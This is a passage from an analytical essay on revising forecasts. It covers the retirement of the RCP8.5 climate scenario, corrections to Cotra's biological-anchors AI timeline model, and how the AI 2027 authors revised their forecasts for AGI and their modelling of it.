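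In High, the highest of the new scenarios, governments abandon their climate policies, countries turn inward and the fall in renewable costs may stall. Van Vuuren and colleagues designed it to have emissions "as high as plausible". They expected emissions in 2100 to be about a third above today's, and warming of almost 3.5°C at most. The final emissions data came out in September. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, FaIR, with 841 settings to represent uncertainty about the climate. Emissions below are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

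| Scenario | Emissions in 2100 | Total, 2024–2100 | Median warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5, the old highest | 126 | 7,600 | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| High, the new highest | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium, current policies | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| SSP1-1.9, the old lowest | – | 110 | 1.5°C |
| Very Low, the new lowest | −6 | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

Every row uses the same climate model, so the fall from 4.6°C to 3.3°C at the top comes from the emissions, not from a revised estimate of how strongly the climate responds to them. RCP8.5 gives 4.9°C in this model, more than SSP5-8.5, because it has more methane and nitrous oxide.

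Not all of the fall reflects new information about the world, because the rule for choosing the top scenario also changed. The designers of the RCPs wanted to cover the published literature, so they took a scenario from near its upper edge. Van Vuuren and colleagues wanted the highest emissions they could still defend as plausible. That rule might have led to a top scenario lower than RCP8.5 even in 2011.

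The lowest scenario moved up at the same time. In SSP1-1.9, global emissions fell steeply from 2020, but actual emissions kept rising. Very Low, the new lowest scenario, therefore has almost three times the carbon dioxide emissions over the rest of the century, and warming peaks at around 1.8°C before carbon removal brings it down. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that some overshoot of 1.5°C now "seems unavoidable", and Hausfather puts the chance at about 90% even in Very Low. This is the clearest genuine update in the set, since SSP1-1.9 gave a dated path that anyone could check against the data. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary by the consortium of modelling groups that produce such scenarios, presents the lower top and higher bottom of the range together, but most of the public argument has been about the top.

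### Three readings of the retirement

One reading of RCP8.5's retirement is that climate policy and cheap renewables averted the future it described. There is good evidence that they averted at least some growth in emissions. Global emissions had risen by 30% in the decade before 2011, and it wasn't far-fetched to expect fossil fuel use to keep growing for decades. Most baselines at the time ended the century at 55 to 73 billion tonnes a year. The new High scenario, in which governments dismantle their climate policies, only reaches the bottom of that range. Even if governments abandoned climate policy today, cheap solar panels would still be available, which modellers in 2011 mostly didn't count on.

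Policy also helped make solar panels cheap, through early government research in the United States, subsidies in Germany and Japan, and Chinese investment, so Hausfather and colleagues don't try to separate the effects of policy and technology. But the world can only have averted RCP8.5 in particular if it was heading there, and a scenario near the 90th percentile of baselines was never good evidence that it was.

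On another reading, RCP8.5 was never plausible, so its retirement is no sign of progress. Pielke, a long-standing critic of the scenario, calls SSP5-8.5 the "retired reference scenario", which draws attention to how researchers had used it. The blog post *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead* quotes the sentence from van Vuuren and colleagues and restates it as "The high end scenarios are Implausible". This drops the words "have become", which imply that the scenarios were once plausible, the point in dispute.

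The case that RCP8.5 was never plausible rests mainly on facts available in 2011, such as coal reserves and how fast solar panels had been getting cheaper. If that case is right, retiring the scenario corrects an old error, which can still be a genuine update. Van Vuuren and colleagues mention the criticism of the scenario, but the three reasons they give are all changes in the world. Keywan Riahi, the lead author of the 2011 paper, is a co-author, and van Vuuren also helped design the older scenarios. People in that position may find it easier to write that a scenario has become implausible than that it always was. They may still be right, but their involvement is a reason to look for evidence outside their paper.

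The coal argument against RCP8.5 is weaker than it looks, at least on its own. Riahi and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario used far more fossil fuel than anyone could then extract profitably, and relied on resources that better technology or higher prices might open up. Van Vuuren and colleagues say the new High scenario also burns considerably more than all known reserves, but less than estimated total resources. A critic who rejects RCP8.5 only because it exceeds reserves ought to reject High too. The stronger objection is that RCP8.5 combined a huge coal boom with rapid population growth, slow gains in efficiency and poor progress in renewables, and required all of them to last for ninety years.

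Hausfather and colleagues concede much of this, writing that a tripling of emissions by 2100 may never have been particularly plausible, while a doubling was possible. That seems about right. It also means that even if RCP8.5 was never plausible, that would not settle whether the world has made progress, because progress depends on where the world was really heading.

President Trump offered a third reading in May 2026, when he posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC made no such admission. It had left writing the scenario to researchers, and the scientists who retired SSP5-8.5 work in a project of the World Climate Research Programme. RCP8.5 is an assumption about emissions, and Riahi and colleagues never claimed that it would happen, so it can't be wrong in the way a forecast can. Its retirement also doesn't test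 the climate models that use it. Comparing past warming projections with observations is a much better test.

The post's criticism is fair when applied to people who presented RCP8.5 as the expected future. They made a forecast, whether or not they meant to, and it looks badly wrong. If they left out the conditions in the 2011 paper, they can't now use those conditions as a defense. Hausfather and colleagues point out that High, one of the new scenarios, assumes the kind of policy rollback that Trump's administration supports.

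### How much credit to claim

To estimate how much progress the world has made, Hausfather and colleagues needed to know how much it would have warmed otherwise. They accept that nobody can observe this. As a substitute they took the full range of baseline scenarios in the database behind the IPCC's 2022 report, which gives average warming of about 3.5°C in 2100. They then subtracted the 2.8°C that they calculated for Medium, in which governments keep the policies of 2025 and add no more:

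3.5°C − 2.8°C = 0.7°C

RCP8.5 gives about 4.5°C on the same basis, so starting there would yield a reduction of 1.7°C. That is one degree more than the reduction from the average baseline, because RCP8.5 starts one degree higher. The extra degree comes from treating the top of the range as its middle, not from solar panels or carbon taxes.

| Starting point | Warming in 2100 | Apparent progress |
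|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | 4.5°C | 1.7°C |
| Average baseline | 3.5°C | 0.7°C |
| Lowest baselines | about the same as Medium | close to zero |

The last row follows from two remarks by Hausfather and his co-authors. Some baselines had emissions as low as RCP4.5 without any climate policy, and the Medium scenario has roughly the same emissions as RCP4.5's successor. Someone who starts from those baselines could conclude that a generation of climate policy had achieved almost nothing. All three subtractions are correct and use starting points from published work. A government seeking praise for its policies will prefer the top row, and opponents of those policies will prefer the bottom one.

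The average is easier to defend than either extreme, partly because other estimates agree with it. Before the Paris Agreement of 2015, the International Energy Agency expected baseline warming of 3.5°C and the research group Climate Action Tracker expected 3.6°C. Both groups published these estimates at the time, before anyone knew how cheap solar power would become. Climate Action Tracker has since updated its estimate for current policies, which fell from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026. This fall of about 1°C is better evidence of progress than the gap between two unrelated scenarios, because the same group was answering much the same question at both dates.

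The 0.7°C estimate of progress could be too low or too high. Modellers produced many of the baselines in the database after 2011, when clean energy had already become cheaper, so the average is probably lower than it would have been in 2011, and the calculation understates the progress. But the final emissions data raised the estimate for Medium from 2.8°C to 2.9°C, which would cut the progress to 0.6°C. The database average also depends on which modelling groups submitted the most scenarios, so it isn't an expected value in the sense forecasters use.

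Hausfather and colleagues say that progress has lowered "expected" warming, but van Vuuren and colleagues warn that Medium should not be considered the most likely scenario. Governments may strengthen their policies or abandon them. Strictly, the 0.7°C is the difference between two projections, each of which depends on its own set of conditions. Calling it a fall in expected warming treats both projections as forecasts, which is a milder form of the mistake people made with RCP8.5. The designers of the RCPs avoided having a middle scenario, but the new set has seven scenarios, including one named Medium, and people may well soon start citing it as the future that scientists expect.

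### Four degrees is still possible

Emissions are only one source of uncertainty about future warming. The climate may respond more strongly than the best estimate, and warming soils and oceans may absorb less of the carbon dioxide that people emit. The range for the High scenario in 2100 is 2.6°C to 4.4°C, so warming of more than 4°C remains possible even with less than half the final-year emissions of SSP5-8.5. Hausfather gives even the Medium scenario about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100.

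The odds rise after 2100 because warming continues as long as net carbon dioxide emissions stay above zero. By 2150 the chance of exceeding 4°C is about 25% in Medium and 60% in High, and High has roughly a 20% chance of passing 5°C. These figures come from a simple model that Hausfather's colleagues had already adjusted to fit the IPCC's assessment of the climate. Modelers have only begun to run the new scenarios in full climate models, most of which will calculate how much carbon dioxide stays in the air instead of taking it as an input. That calculation could widen the ranges.

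Research that used RCP8.5 to study a very hot world therefore keeps much of its value, if readers tie its results to a level of warming and not to a date. A finding about harvests at 4°C describes what would happen at that level of warming, whichever emissions scenario produced it. The IPCC has also raised its assessment of the risks at any given level of warming, so a lower estimate of future warming doesn't necessarily mean a lower estimate of the harm.

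## Biological anchors: was one wrong parameter the reason an AI forecast came out too late?

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human work are harder to judge than old projections of solar capacity or emissions, which can be compared with what has been installed or emitted so far. AI has not reached that point yet, so critics who call such a forecast wrong are usually comparing it with newer forecasts.

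The best-known example is a model that Ajeya Cotra released as a draft report in 2020, when she was a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Its median date for the arrival of "transformative" AI was about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that this date no longer seems plausible, and he blames the error mainly on one number.

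### How the model reaches a date

Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, projected how much developers could use each year, and looked for the year when that would be enough.

The requirement came from comparisons with biology, which is why people call the model "biological anchors". For several of these, Cotra estimated how much computation a human brain performs, assumed an AI system of similar size, and used known relations between size and training data to work out how much data the system would need. She also had to guess how long the system would have to work on a task before it could learn from the result, and her median for this "horizon" was several hours. For a language model predicting the next word, the horizon is about one second in human terms. Training takes 3,600 times as much computation if each example lasts an hour instead.

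Another, much larger anchor counted all the computation in the brains of all animals throughout evolution, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes. Cotra couldn't know which anchor was right, so she took a weighted average.

She projected the supply by combining trends in how much companies would spend on a training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result. Together these determine "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A developer who uses twice as much computation as last year, with algorithms three times as efficient, has six times the effective compute.

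In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) restated her 2020 results alongside new ones. In 2020, she gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of about 2050. Her probability reached 10% only around 2032, so arrival by 2030 was in the tail of her forecast.

### What Cotra changed in 2022

The new figures were her personal probabilities. In 2020 these had been close to the model's output.

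| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for "transformative". In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research work would be enough, because the other abilities would follow quickly. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up their work tenfold would cut that to one year.

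The new median is therefore for a somewhat easier question, and part of the ten-year shift comes from the change in definition. But if Cotra is right about the speed-up, the date for the old, harder question should also move earlier.

Most of her other reasons also came from further thought. She decided that the system wouldn't need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so shorter horizons might suffice. She gave more weight to the possibility that scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. She also allowed for profitable AI attracting more investment and for AI helping with its own development, both of which her 2020 trends had left out.

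Only a few of Cotra's reasons came from new data. AI systems had kept improving as developers made them larger, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted. Cotra also found that her figure for how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low. One piece of evidence favored a later forecast. Companies had done less than she expected to turn language models into useful products, although OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022.

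Cotra raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which roughly triples the odds. She did this calculation herself and attributed the change to her observations and to "logical updates from thinking more". Thinking more can correct an error, and she left the old figures on record, so this was a genuine update, apart from the changed definition.

Some of the error was foreseeable, because the 2020 report had noted among its open questions that its trends ignored how investment affects the pace of research. But the report also left out events that might halt AI research, such as strict regulation, which made the date too early.

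Cotra was unusually frank about the pressures on her. A large revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to revise too little. Nordhaus and Durlauf had suspected the same of economic forecasters. But she was also under pressure to move her dates earlier, because most of her friends expected AI soon. In two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late, and almost never that they were too early.

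### The number that Alexander blames

Cotra's list of reasons didn't include a new measurement of algorithmic progress, the number that Alexander thinks caused most of the forecast's error. He relies on a 2025 "report card", John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which compares the inputs of a successor to Cotra's model with measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. These are Alexander's figures for yearly growth, except the 2.8, which follows from the other two expected figures.

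| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in a training run | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra based the expected gain in efficiency mostly on one paper. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this rate to about 1.3-fold because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but not on a transformative system that nobody has built. According to Alexander, later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

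Alexander puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across the board, at about twelve orders of magnitude, or twelve factors of ten. At a constant rate of growth, the time this takes is

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Inputs | Yearly growth | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| All as expected | 3.6 times | 21.6 |
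| Only computation corrected | 4.7 times | 17.9 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 8.3 times | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 11.7 |

Counting from 2020, the corrections move the date from about 2042 to about 2032. Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the 9.9-year change in either order: 8.5 years if we correct it first and 6.2 if we correct it second. Most of the error came from Cotra's source rather than her adjustment, because using the source's figure of 1.7 without lowering it would still have given about 18 years.

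This calculation is much simpler than Cotra's model, which is why even the expected inputs give a date well before 2050. For example, she gave only an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would work without an astronomical amount of computation. If the other 20% adds little before mid-century, her median is the date by which five-eighths of that 80% has accumulated, which is later than the date for half of it.

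### What the report card found

Crox worked with Tom Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023. Davidson used it to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. In the model, AI that automates some research tasks speeds up work on chips and algorithms, which brings more capable AI sooner. Alexander says this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043, while Crox gives the model's original date as about 2040.

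Crox's growth figures show an even wider gap than Alexander's. Davidson's model assumes growth of about 2.5 times a year, while the measured rate is about 12 times a year. But when Crox changed only the growth rate, to the faster figure, the date only moved to late 2034. To get earlier dates, he also lowered the computation that AGI would require from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³².

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
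|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's headline of 2030 is his mean estimate after he also allowed for growth to slow down and considered faster and slower cases.

Alexander writes that recalculating Davidson's model "with Epoch's numbers" gives 2030, but he doesn't mention the lower requirement. The omission matters because the lower requirement accounts for about six to eight of the eleven years between 2040 and late 2028. Faster growth accounts for the rest, about five years if Crox enters it first and about three if he enters it second. Crox is more careful than Alexander, saying that the growth figures explain about half of the change and calling the lower requirement the "more debatable" decision.

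Crox derived the lower requirement from what AI could already do. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had about 10²⁷ operations of effective compute, measured in terms of 2022 algorithms, and could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from automating 1% of tasks to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. From 2.5%, a little over five remain, so full automation would require about 2 × 10³² operations.

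The weak point is the 2.5% figure, which Crox admits is hard to ground in data and for which he suggests a range of 1% to 10%. His best evidence is a set of research engineering tasks on which AI systems scored about as well as people given four hours. These results show that the systems could do something useful, but not what share of a researcher's job they could take over. The distance from 2.5% to 100% also comes from Davidson's judgement, so Crox has replaced one uncertain requirement with another that rests on more recent observations.

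### Does the repair pass the tests?

The growth figures are a good explanation because people doubted them early. When Cotra made the forecast in 2020, she wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that this part of the forecast depended on a single paper. Two years after the report, the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn correctly guessed that progress would be faster than Cotra had assumed. A reader of her 2022 post also asked about newer data that suggested efficiency was doubling every year.

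Evidence that doesn't depend on arrival dates also supports the higher figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Another study estimated about three times, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about four.

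These figures are still uncertain. Crox notes that Epoch had few data points, combined different evaluations and couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data. His conservative case assumes a gain of only 1.5-fold a year. If computation also grows 3.6-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude would take 16.4 years, until about 2036.

The wrong input still counts against the forecast, because predicting effective compute was part of Cotra's job. Hobbhahn also pointed to a structural error in the model, which treated quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress as single known values, even though Cotra had said she knew little about that rate. If she had given a one-in-four chance to a threefold gain each year, the simple calculation above would have put a quarter of her forecast's probability around 2033, and an early arrival would not have been in the tail.

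The computation that AGI requires is a more serious problem, because nobody can measure it until someone builds such a system. Each order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by 1.8 years if growth is 3.6 times a year, and by about one year if it is 10.7 times a year. An error in the requirement therefore shifts the date less when growth is faster, but Crox's and Davidson's estimates of the requirement differ by almost four orders of magnitude.

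Crox's repair makes a testable prediction. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year from his estimate for late 2024, it will pass his requirement around the start of 2030 and Davidson's in the second half of 2033. If growth holds and AI still can't do most cognitive work in 2031, Crox's requirement will look too low, while Davidson's could still be right. Crox expects limits on spending to slow growth by about then, so anyone testing the prediction will need to check the actual level of effective compute as well as the date.

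Alexander compares the corrected AI model's date, 2030, with what people in the field now expect, and says it "matches the current vibes". This is the closest his argument comes to checking the model against an outcome. When Hausfather and colleagues corrected the inputs of old climate projections, they compared the results with thermometer readings. Current expectations about AI may be wrong, and they aren't independent of the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which documents a later forecasting model, traces a line of forecasts based on the brain's computing power that runs through Cotra and Davidson. If current opinion draws on the same framework and trends, using it to confirm the corrected model is partly circular.

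One wrong parameter explains most of the error in how fast Cotra expected effective compute to grow, but not the whole gap between 2050 and 2030. Nobody yet knows whether 2030 is closer to the truth.

### The case against the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, attacked Cotra's approach in a 2021 essay that called it "the trick that never works". According to Alexander, Yudkowsky didn't trust the anchors and expected a paradigm change to make the whole calculation irrelevant, because the advance would be too different in kind to treat as faster algorithmic progress.

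The method's history gives this some support. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method and arrived at the late 2020s. A method that gives such different dates depends heavily on its other assumptions. But if AGI does arrive in the next few years, Kurzweil and Legg will have been nearly right thirty years in advance, and the claim that the method "never works" will have been too strong. Singling them out afterwards would raise the same problem as singling out Greenpeace's solar scenario.

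A 2026 reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong sided with Yudkowsky. It accepted that people can often estimate an unfamiliar quantity by multiplying rough guesses. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, some errors cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. But the reply argued that this works only when each guess is reasonably close, and that nobody has grounds for thinking that guesses about the computation AGI requires are that close. It said that averaging several such guesses hides the problem, and took the nematodes as a sign that the guesses no longer reflected reality.

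Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the results. That shows that including nematodes made little difference, but not that the brain is a good guide to how much compute it takes to train an AI. The critics are right about the compute requirement. Their objection is much weaker against the growth rates, which people can measure without understanding what AGI would require.

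The two sides also disagree about whether the paradigm has already changed. Since 2024, developers have improved their systems by letting them compute for longer before they answer, which researchers call test-time compute. According to the LessWrong reply, this explains much of the recent progress, since OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while earlier generations each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander agrees that test-time compute matters, but doesn't think it is the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. Even according to the reply, the shift to test-time compute doesn't feel quite like earlier changes of paradigm.

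Neither side can settle this, because Cotra's defenders, like her critics, are deciding what counts as a new paradigm after seeing what happened. Crox suggests that the new techniques could raise algorithmic progress from a factor of three per year to ten or more. Test-time compute would then be covered by raising the value of an existing parameter. But if every advance that speeds up AI counts as algorithmic progress, no advance can show that the model left something out. A fair version of the model would specify in advance which techniques count and how to measure their effect.

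Another critic suspected that social pressure had decided the answer beforehand, and that if Cotra had got algorithmic progress right, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she had little freedom with the algorithmic progress figure because there was only one real study to use. The critic pointed out that in 2022 she moved her median by ten years without using a new figure for algorithmic progress, so she had freedom in other parts of the forecast. This doesn't show that she used that freedom to please anyone, and the same suspicion could apply to forecasters who now agree on dates around 2030.

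The harshest charge against the repair is that it rescues a failed forecast. The forecast of effective compute has failed, and that failure is still visible after the repair. The forecast of arrival has not failed yet, since 2050 is 24 years away. The reply declares Cotra wrong and Yudkowsky right, but like Alexander, it has no outcome to cite as evidence.

### How much credit does Yudkowsky deserve?

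Alexander rejects Yudkowsky's view of the method but calls his case for dates before 2050 "basically on the mark". Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought, either because existing methods would pay off quickly or because researchers looking for better ones would find them before the 2050s. Alexander thinks existing methods did pay off quickly.

As Alexander reports it, the argument gives a direction and a reason, but no date or probability. "Before 2050" is also a weak claim against Cotra's forecast, because she gave it a probability of about 50%. If Yudkowsky had given it 80% and AGI arrived in 2030, the result would favour his forecast over hers by a ratio of only 1.6 (80% to 50%). Even if he had given it 100%, the ratio would be only 2.

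A forecast of arrival before 2032 would have been a much stronger claim, since Cotra gave that only about 10%. If a rival had given it 40%, the likelihood ratio would be 4 in the rival's favor if it came true, and would favor Cotra if it did not. Yudkowsky's argument, at least in Alexander's account, includes no such forecast. If AI does arrive early, he will deserve credit for seeing which way Cotra's forecast was wrong, but not for predicting when AI would arrive.

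## AI 2027 and the revisions that followed it

Unlike Yudkowsky, Daniel Kokotajlo has put dates on his views about AI for years, and he has often changed those dates. He is a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and is far more capable than people by the end of that year. They called it a scenario, but they also called it their "best guess" and said their goal was predictive accuracy, so it was also a forecast of the path they thought most likely.

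### Two forecasters' medians since 2018

In January 2026 the group published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a history of the dates that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland, an experienced competitive forecaster, had given for AGI. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the table below, "inferred" marks a median derived from another forecast, and "recalled" marks one that rests on a later account. The last row applies the group's statement that both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half in spring 2026.

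| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 (inferred) | – |
| 2021 | 2029 (recalled) | 2060 (recalled) |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 (recalled) | – |
| Early 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 (recalled) |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 (recalled) |
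| February to April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 (inferred) |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 (recalled) |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 (inferred) | mid-2033 (inferred) |

The inferred entries are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, which the group reads as a median of perhaps 2070. If he had assumed the same chance every year, his median would have been about 2061. The November 2020 entry is his median for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI, so the twenty-year fall within 2020 reflects both a change in his views and a change in the event being forecast.

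Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he moved his median in 2024. He thinks one move came partly from spending time with people who expected AI sooner, although in 2021 he had deliberately discounted their views because he thought the field attracted people who held them. Both men clearly came to expect AGI decades earlier than they once had, but for most of that change, nobody can now tell how much came from evidence and how much from the people around them.

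The record from 2025 onwards is much better. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to December 2030 in one year. Even if the yearly chance of the forecast event were constant, a year passing without it would have moved the median by only one year.

### The first model and its critic

Alongside *AI 2027*, the group published two versions of a model that estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. Such a system would make a company as productive as if it had 30 times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and 30 times as fast. The simpler version started from the research group METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. This version extended the trend to the horizon a superhuman coder would need, then moved the date earlier to account for AI speeding up research along the way.

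In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of its main targets was the assumption that the time horizon might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, then

time for *n* doublings = 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Sixteen doublings take 41 months on this accelerating curve, compared with 80 months at a steady pace. If AI were about a thousand times worse today, it would need 26 doublings. The extra ten would add 50 months at a steady pace but only six on the accelerating curve. No number of doublings could take more than 50 months in total on that curve. The forecast date therefore hardly depends on AI's current capability, which is strange because that capability is the model's main evidence.

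The group defends the curve by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. That is a reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show when it will start or how strong it will be.

Titotal also objected that the model's method of estimating research speed-ups between the present and the superhuman coder implied implausible rates of past progress. Replying for himself and Kokotajlo, Lifland accepted that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model properly, and that their forecasts for one benchmark conflicted with the time-horizon trend. They also dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth and paid titotal $500. But they kept the accelerating curve and did not think the critique should move their overall median much.

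In July, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. He attributes this to corrections to the model and to evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down ("downlift"). Either is a good reason for a genuine update.

### The rebuilt model of December 2025

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model still extends the time-horizon trend, but uses it to estimate how much effective compute would be needed for an "automated coder", a system that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. It then estimates how long AI would take to match the best researchers' judgement about which experiments to run, and how quickly AI would improve itself after that.

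With every parameter set to Lifland's median value, the old model gave January 2027 for the arrival of the superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. The group broke down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Delay | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter values | about 1 year | 0.6 years from a slower measured trend, the rest mostly re-estimates |
| Weaker effect of automating AI research | about 2 years | corrected structure, including a bug |
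| Slower growth of compute and staff | about 1 year | revised inputs |
| Experiments that need compute | about 1 year | corrected structure |

The largest item involves an assumption in the old model that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would also permanently grow twice as fast. But researchers who work twice as fast also reach the harder problems sooner, so part of the gain wears off. The group writes that it had not noticed it was making this assumption.

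The other part concerns AI systems on the way to the superhuman coder. The old model assumed that a system halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, would provide half the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If a superhuman coder made research five times faster, for example, a system halfway there would make it 2.2 times faster. The new model estimates much smaller speed-ups from these intermediate systems. Half of that difference came from a bug, and half from the group's earlier choice of an optimistic method.

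Experiments mattered because software progress in the old model had depended only on labour. A company with a thousand AI programmers still has to wait for computers to run their experiments.

The group says that modelling changes moved its views more than new evidence did. The slower growth of the 80% time horizon, the clearest new evidence in the list, accounts for only 0.6 years of the five-year delay. That figure also leaves out a contrary sign, the good performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% horizon. Most of the delay came from repairing the model, though some of the revised inputs may also reflect new data.

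The five-year figure also depends on which version of the old model is used as the baseline. The version with steady exponential growth gave September 2028, which makes the delay 3.25 years. The group preferred the accelerating version, which is the fairer comparison because the new model also accelerates with Lifland's parameters. Applying the changes in a different order could also shift years of the delay from one cause to another.

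The critic titotal had objected six months earlier to the intermediate speed-ups, which were part of the largest item. Titotal's main objections also included the accelerating time horizon, but not diminishing returns or the compute needed for experiments. The accelerating time horizon remained after the rebuild and is still important. Kokotajlo calculated that changing only this assumption would push his forecast for an automated coder back five years, to 2034, as much as the whole December revision did. If he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date would be 2030.

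The December revision was a genuine update because it corrected errors that the group identified and explained, and that readers can recognise as errors without knowing when AGI will arrive. It also went against the group's best-known forecast. However, it was not good evidence that AI had slowed down, and no one had tested the new model's dates against an outcome. Lifland had set his own median for the superhuman coder at 2030, later than the old model's December 2028, to allow for unknown mistakes. He wrote that this median now looked "more right", but he could judge that only by comparing it with his newer forecast.

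### Had the authors backed down?

In January 2026 newspapers described Kokotajlo's revised forecast as a postponement of the end of the world. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, reported that the authors had moved their forecast for autonomous programming from 2027 to the early 2030s and expected superintelligence around 2034. Qubit's Hungarian headline, *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), translates as "AI is not developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed".

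The group replied that these reports compared different forecasters and different statistics. For Kokotajlo, 2027 had been the mode, the most likely single year, while the new dates came from running the model with Lifland's median parameters, which gives something closer to a median.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports | 2027, the most likely year | 2034, from the model with Lifland's parameters | 7 years |
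| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |

The reply passes the vintage test because Kokotajlo and Lifland already distinguished their mode from their medians when the scenario was published, so it is not a reinterpretation after the fact. The first note in their *Footnotes* to the original scenario says that it depicts something like their mode and that their medians are somewhat later. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch announcement on Astral Codex Ten, gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028.

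The AI 2027 team had made the scenario easy to misread, though. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP (episode 50, 2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. His median then moved later, but the story stayed in 2027. Readers who saw the title and skipped the footnotes would not have known this, and the team did not explain it on the front page until November 2025, in a dated note. They concede that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new modes very prominently.

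Newspapers correctly reported that both men now expected AGI later, but they overstated the change, making it two or nearly three times its actual size. Qubit's explanation was also mostly wrong, because most of the delay in the forecasts came from corrections to the model. Kokotajlo had encouraged that explanation by posting in November that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

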